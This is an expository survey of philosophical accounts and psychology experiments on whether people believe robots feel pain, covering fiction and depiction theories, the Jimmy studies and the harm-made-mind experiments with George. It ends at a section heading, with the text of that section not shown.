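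Coghlan prefers to compare robots with puppets and film characters. In *Sleepless in Seattle*, a woman played by Rita Wilson weeps as she retells the plot of an older film, *An Affair to Remember*, whose heroine, Terry, is disabled after a car hits her. The men with her are unmoved and tease her, and she starts to laugh at herself. Coghlan argues that her beliefs never changed and that she only stopped being engrossed in Terry's story. She never thought that a real woman had been hurt, and it would have been crazy for her to consider sending Terry a sympathy card. The men never supposed that she believed the story either.

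If people respond to robots in this way, Ruth was engrossed when she said "It's hurting" and no longer engrossed when she said "Of course not", so she didn't have to change her mind in between. This is simpler than supposing that her confidence shifted. Coghlan adds that we can even say "she believes the puppet is sad" of someone watching a puppet show, and mean only that she has understood which emotion the puppet is showing. But everyone already agrees about Terry. The comparison shows that people can cry and use mental words without belief, and we still have to find out whether robots are like films in this respect.

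Coghlan also suggests that many people may find the idea of a despairing robot senseless, like the idea of a despairing rock. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became known for arguing that the company's chatbot LaMDA had feelings. Coghlan thinks many people would regard him as sadly out of touch with reality, rather than mistaken about a hard question. If people do find the idea of a robot with feelings senseless, this counts most against the claim that they believe it unconsciously. A man who is curt with his mother-in-law might unconsciously believe that she resents him, and he would understand the suggestion even while denying it. If he couldn't make sense of it, we would doubt that he had ever believed it.

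He gives no evidence of how many people think this way, and there is some reason to doubt that most do. Audiences easily follow films in which robots suffer. When Ruth was asked "Did it feel anything?", she answered promptly and didn't look puzzled, though she might have answered just as promptly if asked about a rock.

Coghlan says that the belief claim may be a popular myth and that those who make it now have to defend it, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. He wants evidence of a different kind of response from the politeness and pity people already show robots, and thinks it might be found. More examples of those reactions, or stronger ones, would not be enough. Similar brain scans from people watching a human and a robot in distress would not be enough either, because we would still have to ask what the people in the scanner believed. He allows that belief may be more common with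 chatbots that converse fluently, but urges caution because users who report that they believed a chatbot had feelings may not mean that it had them as humans and animals do.

### Robots as fictional characters

Coghlan drew on *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016), in which Rodogno asks whether elderly people who respond warmly to robot pets are being sentimental. Rodogno approaches the question through a well-known puzzle about fiction, a set of statements that each look true but can't all be true.

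- Readers pity Anna Karenina.
- Nobody can pity a person without believing that she suffers.
- Readers of the novel don't believe that Anna Karenina suffers, because they know that she never existed.

Many people would reject the claim that pitying something requires believing it suffers. If they are right, pity for a robot doesn't prove that anyone believes it suffers. Rodogno says that when a robot pet seems glad to see him, his joy may involve "entertaining the thought (without believing) that it is happy to see me". He also points out that readers who pity Anna Karenina don't try to console her.

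In a Japanese paper on social robots and the philosophy of fiction, Gengen Kusano sets out a matching "paradox of social robots". But Kusano denies that people are in fact playing make-believe with robots in the sense of Kendall Walton, the philosopher who explained fiction as a game with props. Kusano suggests there may instead be an aesthetic norm that people *should* regard social robots as fictions, which many people could fail to follow.

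Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, describes a social robot as a mechanical object with a "fictional overlay". She places robots between novels, where the novelist lays out a character for the reader, and teddy bears, where the child invents one unaided. A robot's designer supplies movements, looks and sounds, and the user builds a character on them. She applies this to the colonel who stopped the landmine test. His feelings when the robot lost a leg may have been indistinguishable from those he would have had for a sniffer dog, but he need not have put the two in the same category.

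Sweeney says people "toggle between" the emotional pull of the character and their knowledge that it is a physical object without feelings. On this view, Ruth would have been attending to the character when she lowered the mallet and to the object when she drank her tea. Coghlan instead describes the switch as one between being engrossed and not being engrossed. He also thinks that talk of an overlay suits a vacuum cleaner better than a robot whose misery anyone can see. Neither thinks that people switch between believing and disbelieving that the robot is in pain.

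Sweeney's main concern is whether our feelings for robots give us a reason to grant them rights, and she recommends her model partly because it lets us keep those feelings without granting rights. In her later book, *Social Robots* (2023), she likewise concludes that attachment to the character is valuable but doesn't require us to give the character moral consideration. The model can be good advice about how to think of robots even if some people don't think of them that way, so it is weaker evidence about what people believe than it first appears.

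### Robots as depictions

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer, who studies how people talk to robots, argue that people understand a social robot as they understand a ventriloquist's dummy. People keep track of the raw material, the depiction and the character all at once. Clark and Fischer illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. A visitor can point at it and say "That is marble quarried in Carrara", "That is a statue of the biblical David", or "That is David preparing to slay Goliath". All three statements are true because "that" refers to something different in each.

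Ruth's toy is likewise three things: a set of motors and a loudspeaker, a model of a small animal, and the animal that the model depicts. "It's hurting" and "it felt nothing" are both true if "it" refers to the depicted animal in the first and the motors in the second, so Ruth can say both without contradicting herself. An owner who says that her robot dog is sad and needs charging switches from the depicted dog to the machine within a single sentence.

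The character's setting also matters. We imagine ourselves in Hamlet's Denmark, but we imagine the character that a dummy or robot represents as being in the room with us, where the prop is. Someone who talks to that character knowingly takes part in a pretence. Clark and Fischer describe a Danish woman, whom they call Beth, who raised her glass when a robot waiter said "Cheers!", although the robot had no arms to raise one. She then turned her head and talked to her friends in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Her companions didn't respond to the robot. Clark and Fischer think people respond differently because some are less willing to play along.

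Clark and Fischer also draw on a study of 90 young people, aged 9 to 15, who spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said Robovie had feelings, and 89% said a person could sell it. They explain that "Robovie" can name either the machine or the character, so the participants probably had the character in mind when asked about feelings and the machine when asked about selling.

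Strong emotion is compatible with their account. When researchers showed 150 female students a five-minute clip of a mother grieving in *Steel Magnolias*, about a fifth of them cried. They were sad about the character without needing to believe that the actress had lost a daughter.

The journal published the article with a set of critical commentaries. Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) objected that people treat something that moves and talks as an authentic social agent with a mind, not as a mere representation. In *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer replied that to call something "seen as" a real agent implies that it isn't one, so their critics had conceded the point. This reply fails because a walker who sees a rope as a snake may well believe that it is a snake. Malle and Zhao (2023) had identified the underlying problem: Clark and Fischer sometimes say that robots are depictions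 and sometimes that people conceive of them as depictions. Ruth's toy is a depiction of an animal, but it doesn't follow that she was thinking of it as a depiction when it squealed.

It is also hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they are treating a robot as a depiction or believe it has feelings. Friedman and Tasimi (2023) observe in *The second-order problem of other minds* that people normally hold back with a depiction. Children who pretend to eat plastic fruit don't bite it, and filmgoers don't try to rescue anyone. People hold back with robots too, but they also hold back with real creatures that they think have limited minds or limited moral standing. We buy and sell dogs and make owners pay for the damage their dogs do, but we don't think dogs are depictions. A child who thought Robovie had feelings like a puppy's would also have said that somebody could sell it. The answers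 about Robovie therefore fit the depiction account no better than they fit the view that the children believed it had feelings.

Asking people how they think of the robot may not help much. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, points out that a survey question may be the first time a participant has thought about this. Some participants may also "play along" and describe the character, while others describe the machine. If Clark and Fischer are right, two people with the same view of Robovie could give opposite answers about its feelings.

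Seibt (2023), in *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing*, makes a different kind of objection. She accepts that people take some robot actions as depiction, such as a ceremonial bow by the humanoid robot Asimo, but she thinks they take it as real pointing when Asimo points to the right. Research on the early, preconscious stages of social perception also finds that robot movements trigger many of the same mechanisms as human ones, with no sign that people process them as mere portrayals. She concludes that an interaction can't be half actual and half fictional. For example, a rescue robot can give someone an order on behalf of the rescue service, but not in the role of a fictional character such as Hamlet.

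Seibt is surely right that a robot's order to leave a burning building is a real order, and Clark and Fischer agree that a robot character can do real things, such as kick a real ball. But being in pain, unlike pointing or giving orders, requires feeling something. So we could treat all of Ruth's dealings with the robot as real, including the tap of the mallet and the squeal that followed, and still say that the pain was only depicted. Seibt also mentions the possibility that we may experience a very lifelike robot's smile as an *insincere* smile. Someone might likewise hear a robot's cry as a real cry made without pain. She wouldn't be pretending or describing a character, and she wouldn't believe that the robot was hurt.

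### "Knows", "decides" and "hurts"

Most of these writers treat mental words alike, but the philosopher Hyungrae Noh argues in *Interpreting Ordinary Uses of Psychological and Moral Terms in the AI Domain* (2023) that people mean some of them literally when talking about robots and others not. He studies what ordinary speakers mean when they say that robots know, decide or hurt, rather than whether robots do. He considers three ways in which someone who agrees that "a robot feels pain if it is damaged in some way" might not mean it literally.

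On the technical view, the speaker means that damage will make the robot's program produce pain behaviour. On the habit view, she is following a social habit without thinking, as when people thank a cash machine. On the emotion view, she is expressing her own empathy.

Noh argues that none of these views fits words such as "believes", "knows" and "decides". Against the technical view, he cites studies in which people processed the actions of robots and humans in similar ways. Against the habit view, he cites an experiment in which participants' willingness to say that a robot "knew" something varied with their awareness of what it could do, which should not happen if they were speaking out of mindless habit. Empathy seems to have little to do with such words. He concludes that people use them for robots in much the same sense as for humans.

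Noh reaches the opposite conclusion about emotion words. He discusses a study in which participants read about robots that worked either as salespeople in shops or as companions for lonely people. Participants were more willing to attribute emotions to the companions, but the researchers didn't explain why a social job should make this difference. Noh thinks people feel empathy for the companion and express it by saying that the robot has feelings. He suspects that people in some other experiments rarely attribute pain to robots because the descriptions give them nothing to empathise with. In his view, people who say that a robot is in pain are really referring to their own emotional state.

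If Noh is right, people who say that a robot is in pain don't believe it, though people who say that a robot knows something do. But a link between empathy and talk of pain doesn't show that the talk expresses only empathy. People also feel for an injured dog when they say that it is in pain, and they believe what they say. Empathy could just as well make people believe that the robot is in pain. Noh leaves open why empathy would play this role with robots and not with humans.

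Another difficulty for the emotion view is that it fits what Ruth said with the mallet in her hand much better than it fits agreement with a statement on a questionnaire. "It's hurting!" can vent a feeling, as "Ouch!" can, but "A robot feels pain *if* it is damaged" can't easily do so, because someone who agrees with it has no damaged robot in front of her to feel for. The question "Is it in pain?", asked by someone deciding whether to go on, can't easily vent a feeling either.

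Noh's conclusion about "knows" and "decides" depends on ruling out every other reading, but he leaves out make-believe and describing a depiction. Clark and Fischer would say that the character knows things and the machine doesn't. They treat a pedestrian's question about whether a driverless car has "seen" her as a metaphor. Showing that people use a word literally also doesn't show that they believe what they are saying, since a child at play uses "hurt" in its usual sense.

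Noh's literalism is about what ordinary speakers intend. In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, Carrie Figdor defends a different kind, about where a word properly applies once science has found a shared structure. Neuroscientists say that parts of the brain "decide". The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker dismiss this as nonsense because they think only a whole human being, or something that behaves like one, can decide anything. Figdor replies that a mathematical model first devised to explain human decisions also explains what happens in those parts of the brain. She infers that the word means the same in both cases, and that philosophers should consider letting it cover more things than they used to.

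Figdor's approach does little to support the claim that people who say a machine feels pain believe it. Applying the approach to pain would require a model of human pain that also fitted the robot, but Ruth's toy contains only a sensor and a recording. A more elaborate machine might fit a model of how people detect injury and protect the injured part. A scientist could then say literally that the machine was in pain, while having no view about whether its pain felt like anything. Her statement wouldn't be "as if" talk, but it wouldn't express the belief that supporters of the claim have in mind.

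### Does the as-if reading explain too much?

Unlike a character such as Anna Karenina, a robot is physically present, can be struck, and reacts to what people do. Sweeney herself calls our relation to an embodied character a new experience, and other critics suspect that people are more likely to believe such a character has feelings. Coghlan replies that puppets also have bodies and answer back, sometimes unpredictably, and that readers had something like a continuing relationship with Harry Potter as each new book appeared. Since people don't believe that puppets or book characters have feelings, he sees no reason why a body and a few responses should make them believe that robots do.

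But because robots are present, we can see whether people try to help them. Readers can't console Anna Karenina, so their not trying is weaker evidence than Rodogno suggests. Ruth could do something for the robot, and she did. In Darling's workshop with the Pleo dinosaurs, as Sweeney relates, one woman took the battery out of hers and later admitted, sheepishly, that she had wanted to "spare it the pain". This looks like the robot equivalent of rushing on stage to save Polonius, which theatre audiences never do. A defender of the as-if reading can answer that pulling out a battery takes little effort, and that it is a good move in a game where the battery keeps the character awake. Her sheepishness suggests that she didn't endorse what she had done. Still, she described it as an instinct, and people don't usually play games by instinct. An alief might explain her action better than belief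 or make-believe.

The answer about the battery shows how flexible the as-if reading is. Its defenders can apply it to a remark, a refusal, a rescue, a brain scan and, in the case of chatbots, an explicit report of belief. If no behaviour could count against it, it would be as hard to check as the unconscious belief it is supposed to replace. Coghlan asks for a different kind of response without saying what it would look like. He does accept that some vulnerable people may have real delusions about machines, and his own example implies a further limit. The woman in the film wouldn't send Terry a card, and somebody who did the equivalent for a robot, in earnest and at some personal sacrifice, would be hard to describe as merely engrossed. Friedman and Tasimi think a lack of concern for robots proves little, because people may think that robots have minds of a limited sort. But they think that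 when people call for robots to be protected for the robots' own sake, and not to protect property or discourage cruelty to humans, this does suggest that they take them for real agents.

Some children seem to be an exception. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations*, which surveys accounts of why people treat robots as alive, describes research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues with a humanoid robot called Cog. Children who thought Cog was alive explained its breakdowns by saying, for example, that it was tired. A child at play might say that too. But after the researchers showed them how Cog worked and let them control it, the children still thought it was alive, and some thought it more alive than before. Children who were only pretending would probably have admitted it around then. The finding doesn't carry over to Ruth, because it concerns children, and their beliefs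 about life rather than pain, but it does show that existing evidence can count against the as-if reading.

A sceptic might also apply the argument to animals. If people can call a robot hurt, wince and put down the mallet without believing that it feels pain, perhaps dog owners only talk as if their dogs felt pain. Friedman and Tasimi note that some talk to dogs is partly pretence, since people ask their dogs questions and then supply the answers. Coghlan can reply that dogs are among the cases from which we learned what pain is, so talk of their pain belongs to the literal use that "as if" talk imitates. Owners' behaviour also suggests that they believe their dogs feel pain. They pay vets for painkillers, would be furious to learn that a vet had operated without an anaesthetic, and say yes if someone asks whether the dog was really in pain.

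That last point raises a problem for Coghlan, who thinks we should interpret a chatbot user's statement that she believed it had feelings before we count it as evidence of belief. If so, we should also interpret Ruth's "Of course not" before we count it as evidence against belief. She may have meant only that the robot didn't hurt as a kitten would, or she may have just given the expected answer. Coghlan grants that denials aren't conclusive, but much of the initial doubt that people believe machines feel pain comes from them. We seldom have to decide which statements about a dog's pain to discount, because what owners say in the moment agrees with what they say later and with what they are willing to pay for.

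## Questionnaire experiments on whether a described robot feels pain

Most of the people whom researchers have asked about robot pain read a paragraph about an invented robot, sometimes with a picture, and then rated how far they agreed that it felt pain. This method lets researchers ask hundreds of people the same question and change one detail of the story to see whether the answers change. Unlike Ruth, who had a squealing robot in front of her when she said that it was hurting, these readers have no squeal to react to, so their answers are less likely to be exclamations like hers.

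A reader who agrees that the robot in a story feels pain may mean only that this is true in the story. Anyone who reads about a dragon with a spear in its side will agree that the dragon is in pain, whether or not they believe in dragons. But a reader who says that the robot feels nothing is probably relying on what she believes about robots in general. These stories usually leave open whether the robot feels anything, and readers fill such gaps with what they take to be true of real things, just as they assume that a detective in a novel has lungs.

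### Jimmy and the red box

Philosophers usually group seeing red with feeling pain, because both feel like something to the one who has them. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) asked whether people without philosophical training do the same. Some participants read about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one story Jimmy picks out a red box from boxes of other colours. In another it gets an electric shock and avoids the source. Other participants read the same stories about Timmy, a normal undergraduate.

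Each person answered one question, such as "Did Jimmy see red?", on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 as the midpoint. Sytsma and Machery analysed the answers of 603 people who answered on a website. They counted 372 of them as philosophers because they had some graduate training in philosophy or had chosen it as their main undergraduate subject. The mean answers were as follows.

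| Participants | Jimmy sees red | Jimmy feels pain | Timmy sees red | Timmy feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 non-philosophers | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| 372 philosophers | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |

Non-philosophers tended to accept that Jimmy saw red but deny that it felt pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' concept of a phenomenal state. The ratings also bear on whether people believe a machine feels pain. The 59 non-philosophers who rated Jimmy's pain had read that it reacted to a shock much as an animal would, yet their mean rating was more than three and a half points below the mean for Timmy.

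Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people don't attribute pleasant or unpleasant states to robots. In their later studies, participants tended to deny that the robot Jimmy felt anger (a mean of 3.06). They tended to accept that it smelled isoamyl acetate, an unfamiliar chemical (5.31), but were neutral about whether it smelled bananas (4.11) or vomit (4.15). Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan replied with two experiments on smells and felt emotions. They found that the answers depended on what people assumed about the robot's functions, not on whether the state was pleasant. Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that Sytsma later gave up the original suggestion.

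If Buckwalter and Phelan's explanation also applies to pain, people may deny that Jimmy feels pain partly because they assume that a machine for moving boxes has no such function. They might agree more readily that a robot feels pain if it was designed to protect itself from injury. But a participant who agreed for that reason might mean only that the robot has this function, not that it feels anything.

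### "Sees" and "detects"

People say that an automatic door "sees" a customer without thinking that it experiences anything. McLaughlin and Rose argue in *On the Matter of Robot Minds* that participants who said the robot Jimmy saw red meant similarly that it responded to the redness of the box. They note that butterflies can see yellow in this sense, though they doubt that it feels like anything to be a butterfly. Sytsma and Machery had already answered that if "sees red" were ambiguous, participants should have divided about evenly between the two meanings. McLaughlin and Rose reply that a story about a machine sorting boxes leads nearly everyone to the same meaning.

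Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this suspicion by asking people to choose all the statements that seemed right from a list. Participants could now say that Jimmy "detected green" or "identified the green box". Only 7 of 25 chose "Jimmy saw green". Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, objects that the list must have been flawed, since only 16 of 28 people said that Timmy, a human with normal sight, saw green.

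Sytsma then ran four studies, each with between 85 and 127 participants. In the first, which largely copied the original list, 42% said that Jimmy saw the colour. The share rose above half when he changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", rose again when he moved that statement to the top, and was highest when he removed "detected" from the list. These results seem to confirm, as he concludes, that people are willing to say that a simple robot sees, but they don't show what people mean by it. If some people were using "saw" as the nearest available word for detecting, more of them would choose it once "detected" was gone. However, participants in the last study could still have said that Jimmy located or identified the box, which counts against this explanation.

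Sytsma and Ozdemir later asked people whether Jimmy *experienced* red, and the mean response did not differ significantly from the mean for seeing red. Reuter cites a study of everyday usage, also by Sytsma and a colleague, which indicates that ordinary speakers don't mean by "experience" what philosophers mean. If they did, the result would be strong evidence. In ordinary English, an experience is typically a notable encounter with something, so a participant who says that Jimmy experienced red might mean that the robot came across something red.

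"Feels pain" may also have a weak sense, in which a robot feels pain if it registers damage. Many people are willing to distinguish having pain from feeling it. Reuter and Sytsma asked participants about soldiers who show and report no pain from a serious wound until the battle is over. Given two options, 70.2% said such a soldier has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, and the rest said he has no pain. A researcher who asks whether a robot "is in pain" therefore risks getting answers about damage. Asking whether it *feels* pain reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

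Because of this ambiguity, low ratings for pain are better evidence that people don't believe Jimmy feels pain than high ratings would be that they do. Someone who agrees that Jimmy feels pain may mean only that it registered the shock. Someone who disagrees almost certainly isn't denying that, since Jimmy clearly does register the shock in the story, and is probably denying that Jimmy had a feeling of pain.

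Some of the people who chose 1 may have found the question senseless rather than meant to deny that the robot feels pain. Peressini (2013), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, suggests that asking whether a robot "sees red" or "feels frustrated" may make sense only to people who already think of robots as having experiences. Coghlan suspects that many people find the idea of a robot with feelings senseless. Such participants can't say so on a seven-point scale, and would presumably choose "clearly no". They don't believe that the robot feels pain either, but asking them how *likely* it is would not be very useful.

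### Robot babies and aliens

Jimmy does little, and people might respond differently to a machine that behaves exactly like something they know can suffer. McLaughlin and Rose described a fictional Japanese company, Kymoto, that makes robot babies out of silicon and steel. The robots cry when pinched, crinkle their noses when a fly lands on them, and dirty their nappies. Someone who looked after one for a day couldn't tell it from a real baby. Participants read that a bee had stung both Jane, who is two weeks old, and Jane-R, her robot double, and rated whether each felt pain. They also answered questions about itches, warmth and pressure, and about koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps, each of which had a robot double. The scale ran from 1 to 6, with no neutral midpoint.

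McLaughlin and Rose analysed the answers of 81 people in one study and 170 in another. Both groups rated robots much lower than the corresponding living things. More people attributed sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, although a flytrap behaves nothing like a baby. Participants in the second study also attempted three short puzzles that test whether someone reflects before answering. Those who got all three right were, on the whole, even less willing to say that the robots felt anything.

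McLaughlin and Rose conclude that people care what a thing is made of as well as how it behaves. They cite 2010 work by Bryce Huebner as evidence that people would think a cyborg had feelings if it had a silicon and steel body but a normal human brain. About three quarters of their own participants in each study said that the story about robot babies was at least possible. Participants still tended to deny that the robot felt pain, even though they had read that its cry was exactly like a baby's. Supporters of the belief claim who think that faces and voices produce belief automatically could object that participants only read about the cry and didn't hear it.

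Some participants may simply be repeating the common claim that robots can't feel. There is no such common claim about aliens. *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* describes an experiment in which four groups read about a meeting between a human and an alien, and a fifth read about a similar meeting between two humans. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the alien had a certain belief and that it could have pain. Ratings for pain rose as the researchers gave the alien suitable behaviour and then humanoid features, while ratings for belief depended mainly on its behaviour. So the body seems to affect people's judgements about pain even when no robot is involved.

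Asking about likelihood also lets people who are unsure say directly that there is a small chance a creature can suffer. Someone who chooses 2 on a scale of agreement may mean the same thing, but she may also mean that the creature certainly feels a little pain, or that she would rather not pick the most extreme answer.

### The harm-made mind

Jimmy gets a shock, but nobody in the story is cruel to it. Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner tested the effect of deliberate harm in *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013). In four experiments, people who read about someone deliberately harming a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state attributed more mind to the victim than people who read a version without the harm. In a fifth experiment, harm led people to attribute less mind to a victim who was conscious to begin with.

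The proposed explanation is a process called dyadic completion. It starts from the idea that people understand any moral act as involving a pair.

1. One member of the pair acts on purpose, and the other is helped or harmed by the act.
2. When people read about deliberate cruelty, they recognise the first member at once.
3. A wrong seems to need a victim who can suffer, so they credit whatever the cruel person attacked with the capacity to feel pain.
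4. Having credited it with pain, they credit it with other mental capacities too.

Ward and colleagues describe the result as an "intuitive cognitive error". If people really make this error, they falsely believe, at least while reading, that there is someone there to suffer. But the ratings might rise for other reasons. A reader who thinks stabbing a robot is vicious may choose a higher number to condemn the act. Or she may mean only that the robot suffers in the story.

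Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures instead of text. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic, with or without a burn on one side. A hand either pointed a taser at the face or held out a flower. Participants rated how much they agreed that the face could feel pain, on a seven-point scale. The robot without a burn averaged 2.19 with the taser and 1.93 with the flower, and the burn raised these means to 2.77 and 2.45. The burn's effect was small, and whether the face was human or robotic made a much larger difference.

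The taser, however, made no significant difference to ratings of pain or of mind. This is a problem for dyadic completion if deliberate cruelty makes people look for a victim, because people gave higher ratings to a burned face even when somebody was offering it a flower. Küster and Swiderska reply that a kind act also needs someone to receive it, so the flower might complete the pair just as the taser does. Every picture included a taser or a flower, so the experiment can't rule this out. A simpler explanation is that a wound suggests pain whatever anyone intends.

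The ratings for the human face are surprisingly low, since everybody knows that humans can feel pain. The unharmed human face with the flower had a mean of only 4.32, and the highest mean for any human face was 5.97. Perhaps some participants rated the person in the picture and others rated the computer image, as Clark and Fischer's account of robots as depictions would lead us to expect. If so, some people who rated the robotic face were probably also rating a character.

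### Dr Richardson's scalpel

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test so far of the harm-made mind in robots, reported in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. They repeated the original robot experiment twice and preregistered both attempts, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. After excluding a few participants, mostly for answering too fast, they had 429 people in the first experiment and 677 in the second.

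Participants read about George, a complex social robot that can perform several thousand movements. Half read that George can detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear, as the robot in the 2013 story could, and half read that it has no emotional abilities. In a second paragraph, George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, either frequently re-oils its circuits or, out of envy of the robot's creator, frequently stabs a scalpel into its sensors. In the second experiment, Wieringa and colleagues changed the story so that Richardson had built George himself and stabbed it because he was bored with its upkeep.

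Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that George is capable of experiencing pain, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The table gives the mean rating in each condition, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread.

| Experiment and version of George | Re-oiled | Stabbed |
|---|---|---|
| First, with emotional abilities | 2.61 (1.66) | 2.95 (1.54) |
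| First, without them | 1.84 (1.35) | 2.09 (1.42) |
| Second, with emotional abilities | 2.14 (1.45) | 2.73 (1.82) |
| Second, without them | 1.34 (0.97) | 1.57 (1.24) |

The scalpel raised the ratings in both experiments, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the first and 2% in the second. George's ability to detect and show emotions accounted for 8% and 14%. Wieringa and colleagues had expected harm to matter more when George had emotional abilities, but found no convincing evidence that it did. They note that the effect of harm they found, like those in other recent studies, was much smaller than the one in 2013.

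Participants had far stronger views about Richardson's conduct, which they rated from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"). The means were 5.14 and 5.15 when he used oil but 2.33 and 2.72 when he used the scalpel. Most people condemned the stabbing while denying that George could feel it. In the first experiment they might have been thinking of the creator, whose work Richardson was damaging out of envy, but there was no such person in the second, and participants still thought the stabbing wrong. So people can condemn an attack on a robot without being convinced that the robot can suffer, which suggests that the third step of dyadic completion is at most a weak tendency.

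Participants also rated George on 18 other capacities, such as experiencing fear and making plans. Wieringa and colleagues averaged these ratings to measure how much mind people saw in George. Overall, harm made no detectable difference to this average. The estimated effect was −0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second, but each estimate combines two opposing effects.

- The indirect effect works through pain. Harm raises the pain rating, and people who give a higher pain rating also tend to give a higher rating for mind. This added 0.13 of a point in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.
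- The direct effect is what remains when we compare people who gave the same pain rating. Among them, those who had read about the scalpel credited George with less mind, by 0.18 of a point in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second.

The two nearly cancel out, since 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05 and 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01. In these experiments, then, harm made people slightly less sure that George couldn't feel pain, but left their overall opinion of its mind nearly unchanged.

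Wieringa and colleagues offer several explanations for the direct effect. Readers may deny George a mind to justify what happened to it, as many people do with the animals they eat. They may sympathise at first and then reason their sympathy away. Or they may find a robot with feelings eerie and deny it a mind for their own comfort. A simpler explanation is that a robot with a scalpel through its sensors can sense less, which fits the finding that the direct effect appeared mainly in the ratings for sensation and feeling. Richardson's good care of George in the harmless version may also have affected the ratings, since there was no version in which he simply left it alone.

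The indirect effect also needs some caution, because Wieringa and colleagues randomly assigned who read about the scalpel but not who gave a high pain rating. People who are more generous to robots, or who just prefer higher numbers, will tend to rate George higher for both pain and mind. This could produce part of the indirect effect even if nobody inferred that George had a mind from the thought that it could feel pain.

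### What a rise in the mean can show

The robots' mean pain ratings in these seven-point studies are all well below the midpoint of 4, and the highest is 2.95. Wieringa and colleagues write that participants were "quite unconvinced" that George could feel much pain. They also write that witnessing harm increases the perception that a robot can feel pain, but it doesn't follow that people who see a robot harmed come to believe that it suffers. As an invented example, suppose 100 people rate a robot after a story without harm, and another 100 after a story with harm.

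| Rating | Without harm | With harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 10 | 10 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The mean rises by half a point, close to the largest rise that Wieringa and colleagues found, but nobody in either group agrees that the robot feels pain. The second group only disagrees less strongly. Something similar happened with George, as people who had read about the scalpel were less likely to choose "strongly disagree".

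A mean can also be low when a few people do agree. If 80 people chose 1, ten chose 6 and ten chose 7, the mean would again be 2.1, but a fifth of the group would agree. The standard deviations help to tell these cases apart. In the second experiment, the emotional George had a mean of 2.73 and a standard deviation of 1.82 after the stabbing. With that mean and no ratings above 4, the standard deviation could be at most about 1.48, and only if everyone chose either 1 or 4. At least 6% of participants must therefore have chosen 5 or more. By the same calculation, at least six of the 59 non-philosophers who rated Jimmy's pain were on the "yes" side.

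In the questionnaire studies, the people who agreed that the robot feels pain are the most likely to believe it. Some of them may have meant that the robot registers damage, or that it feels pain in the story, and a few may have answered carelessly. Their agreement also does not have to come from the harm. When Richardson only oiled the emotional George in the first experiment, the answers were again spread too widely for all of them to be 4 or below.

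For the majority who disagreed, the rise could reflect a real change of opinion. A reader who would otherwise have ruled out pain might, after reading about the scalpel, think there is a one in fifty chance that the robot feels it. The story would then have made her unsure, as Ruth may have been, but she still would not believe that the robot feels pain.

She might also choose 2 instead of 1 because she feels sorry for George, or because she has guessed what the researchers are looking for. Psychologists call the cues that allow such guesses "demand characteristics". Someone who reads that a man keeps stabbing a robot, and then has to say whether it can feel pain, may well suspect that the two are connected. Each participant read only one version of the story and couldn't see which detail the researchers had varied, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It also means that the studies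 don't show anyone changing her mind, because the two means come from different people.

### Quick answers and considered ones

Participants in most of these studies had time to think, and some researchers suspect that their first reaction was different. Sytsma describes a model by Fiala, Arico and Nichols on which a face, responsive behaviour or a distinctive way of moving automatically inclines us to attribute many mental states to a thing, including pain. Slower reasoning can then block this, for example when we remember that robots don't feel. On this model, a low rating reflects someone's final conclusion, and she may have been inclined for a moment to say the opposite. Sytsma and Machery described a version of Jimmy with a face on a monitor that changed expression, and people still tended to deny that it felt pain. Defenders of the model can reply that these people also had time to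 reflect.

Wieringa and colleagues similarly suggest that readers may sympathise with George and then reason their sympathy away. They cite earlier research in which people saw more victims in distasteful but apparently harmless acts when they had to respond quickly. They gave their own participants ample time, so they propose experiments that encourage or suppress reflection. For example, some people could rate George under time pressure while holding a long number in mind, and others could think for a minute first. If the scalpel raised pain ratings only in the hurried group, the harm-made mind would look like a slip that people correct as soon as they think, or like an alief. If it raised them equally in both groups, neither description would be enough to explain the effect.

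Even a strong effect among hurried people wouldn't show that people unconsciously believe robots have feelings, as Darling suggests. Viewers call a moving triangle afraid without stopping to think, though they don't believe it is, and readers who were only following the story about George could answer just as fast.

A hurried answer is also still conscious, and an honest denial is no evidence against an unconscious belief. Someone who unconsciously believed the robot felt pain could therefore keep choosing 1, however much the story had affected her.

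## Experiments in which people are asked to hurt or switch off a robot

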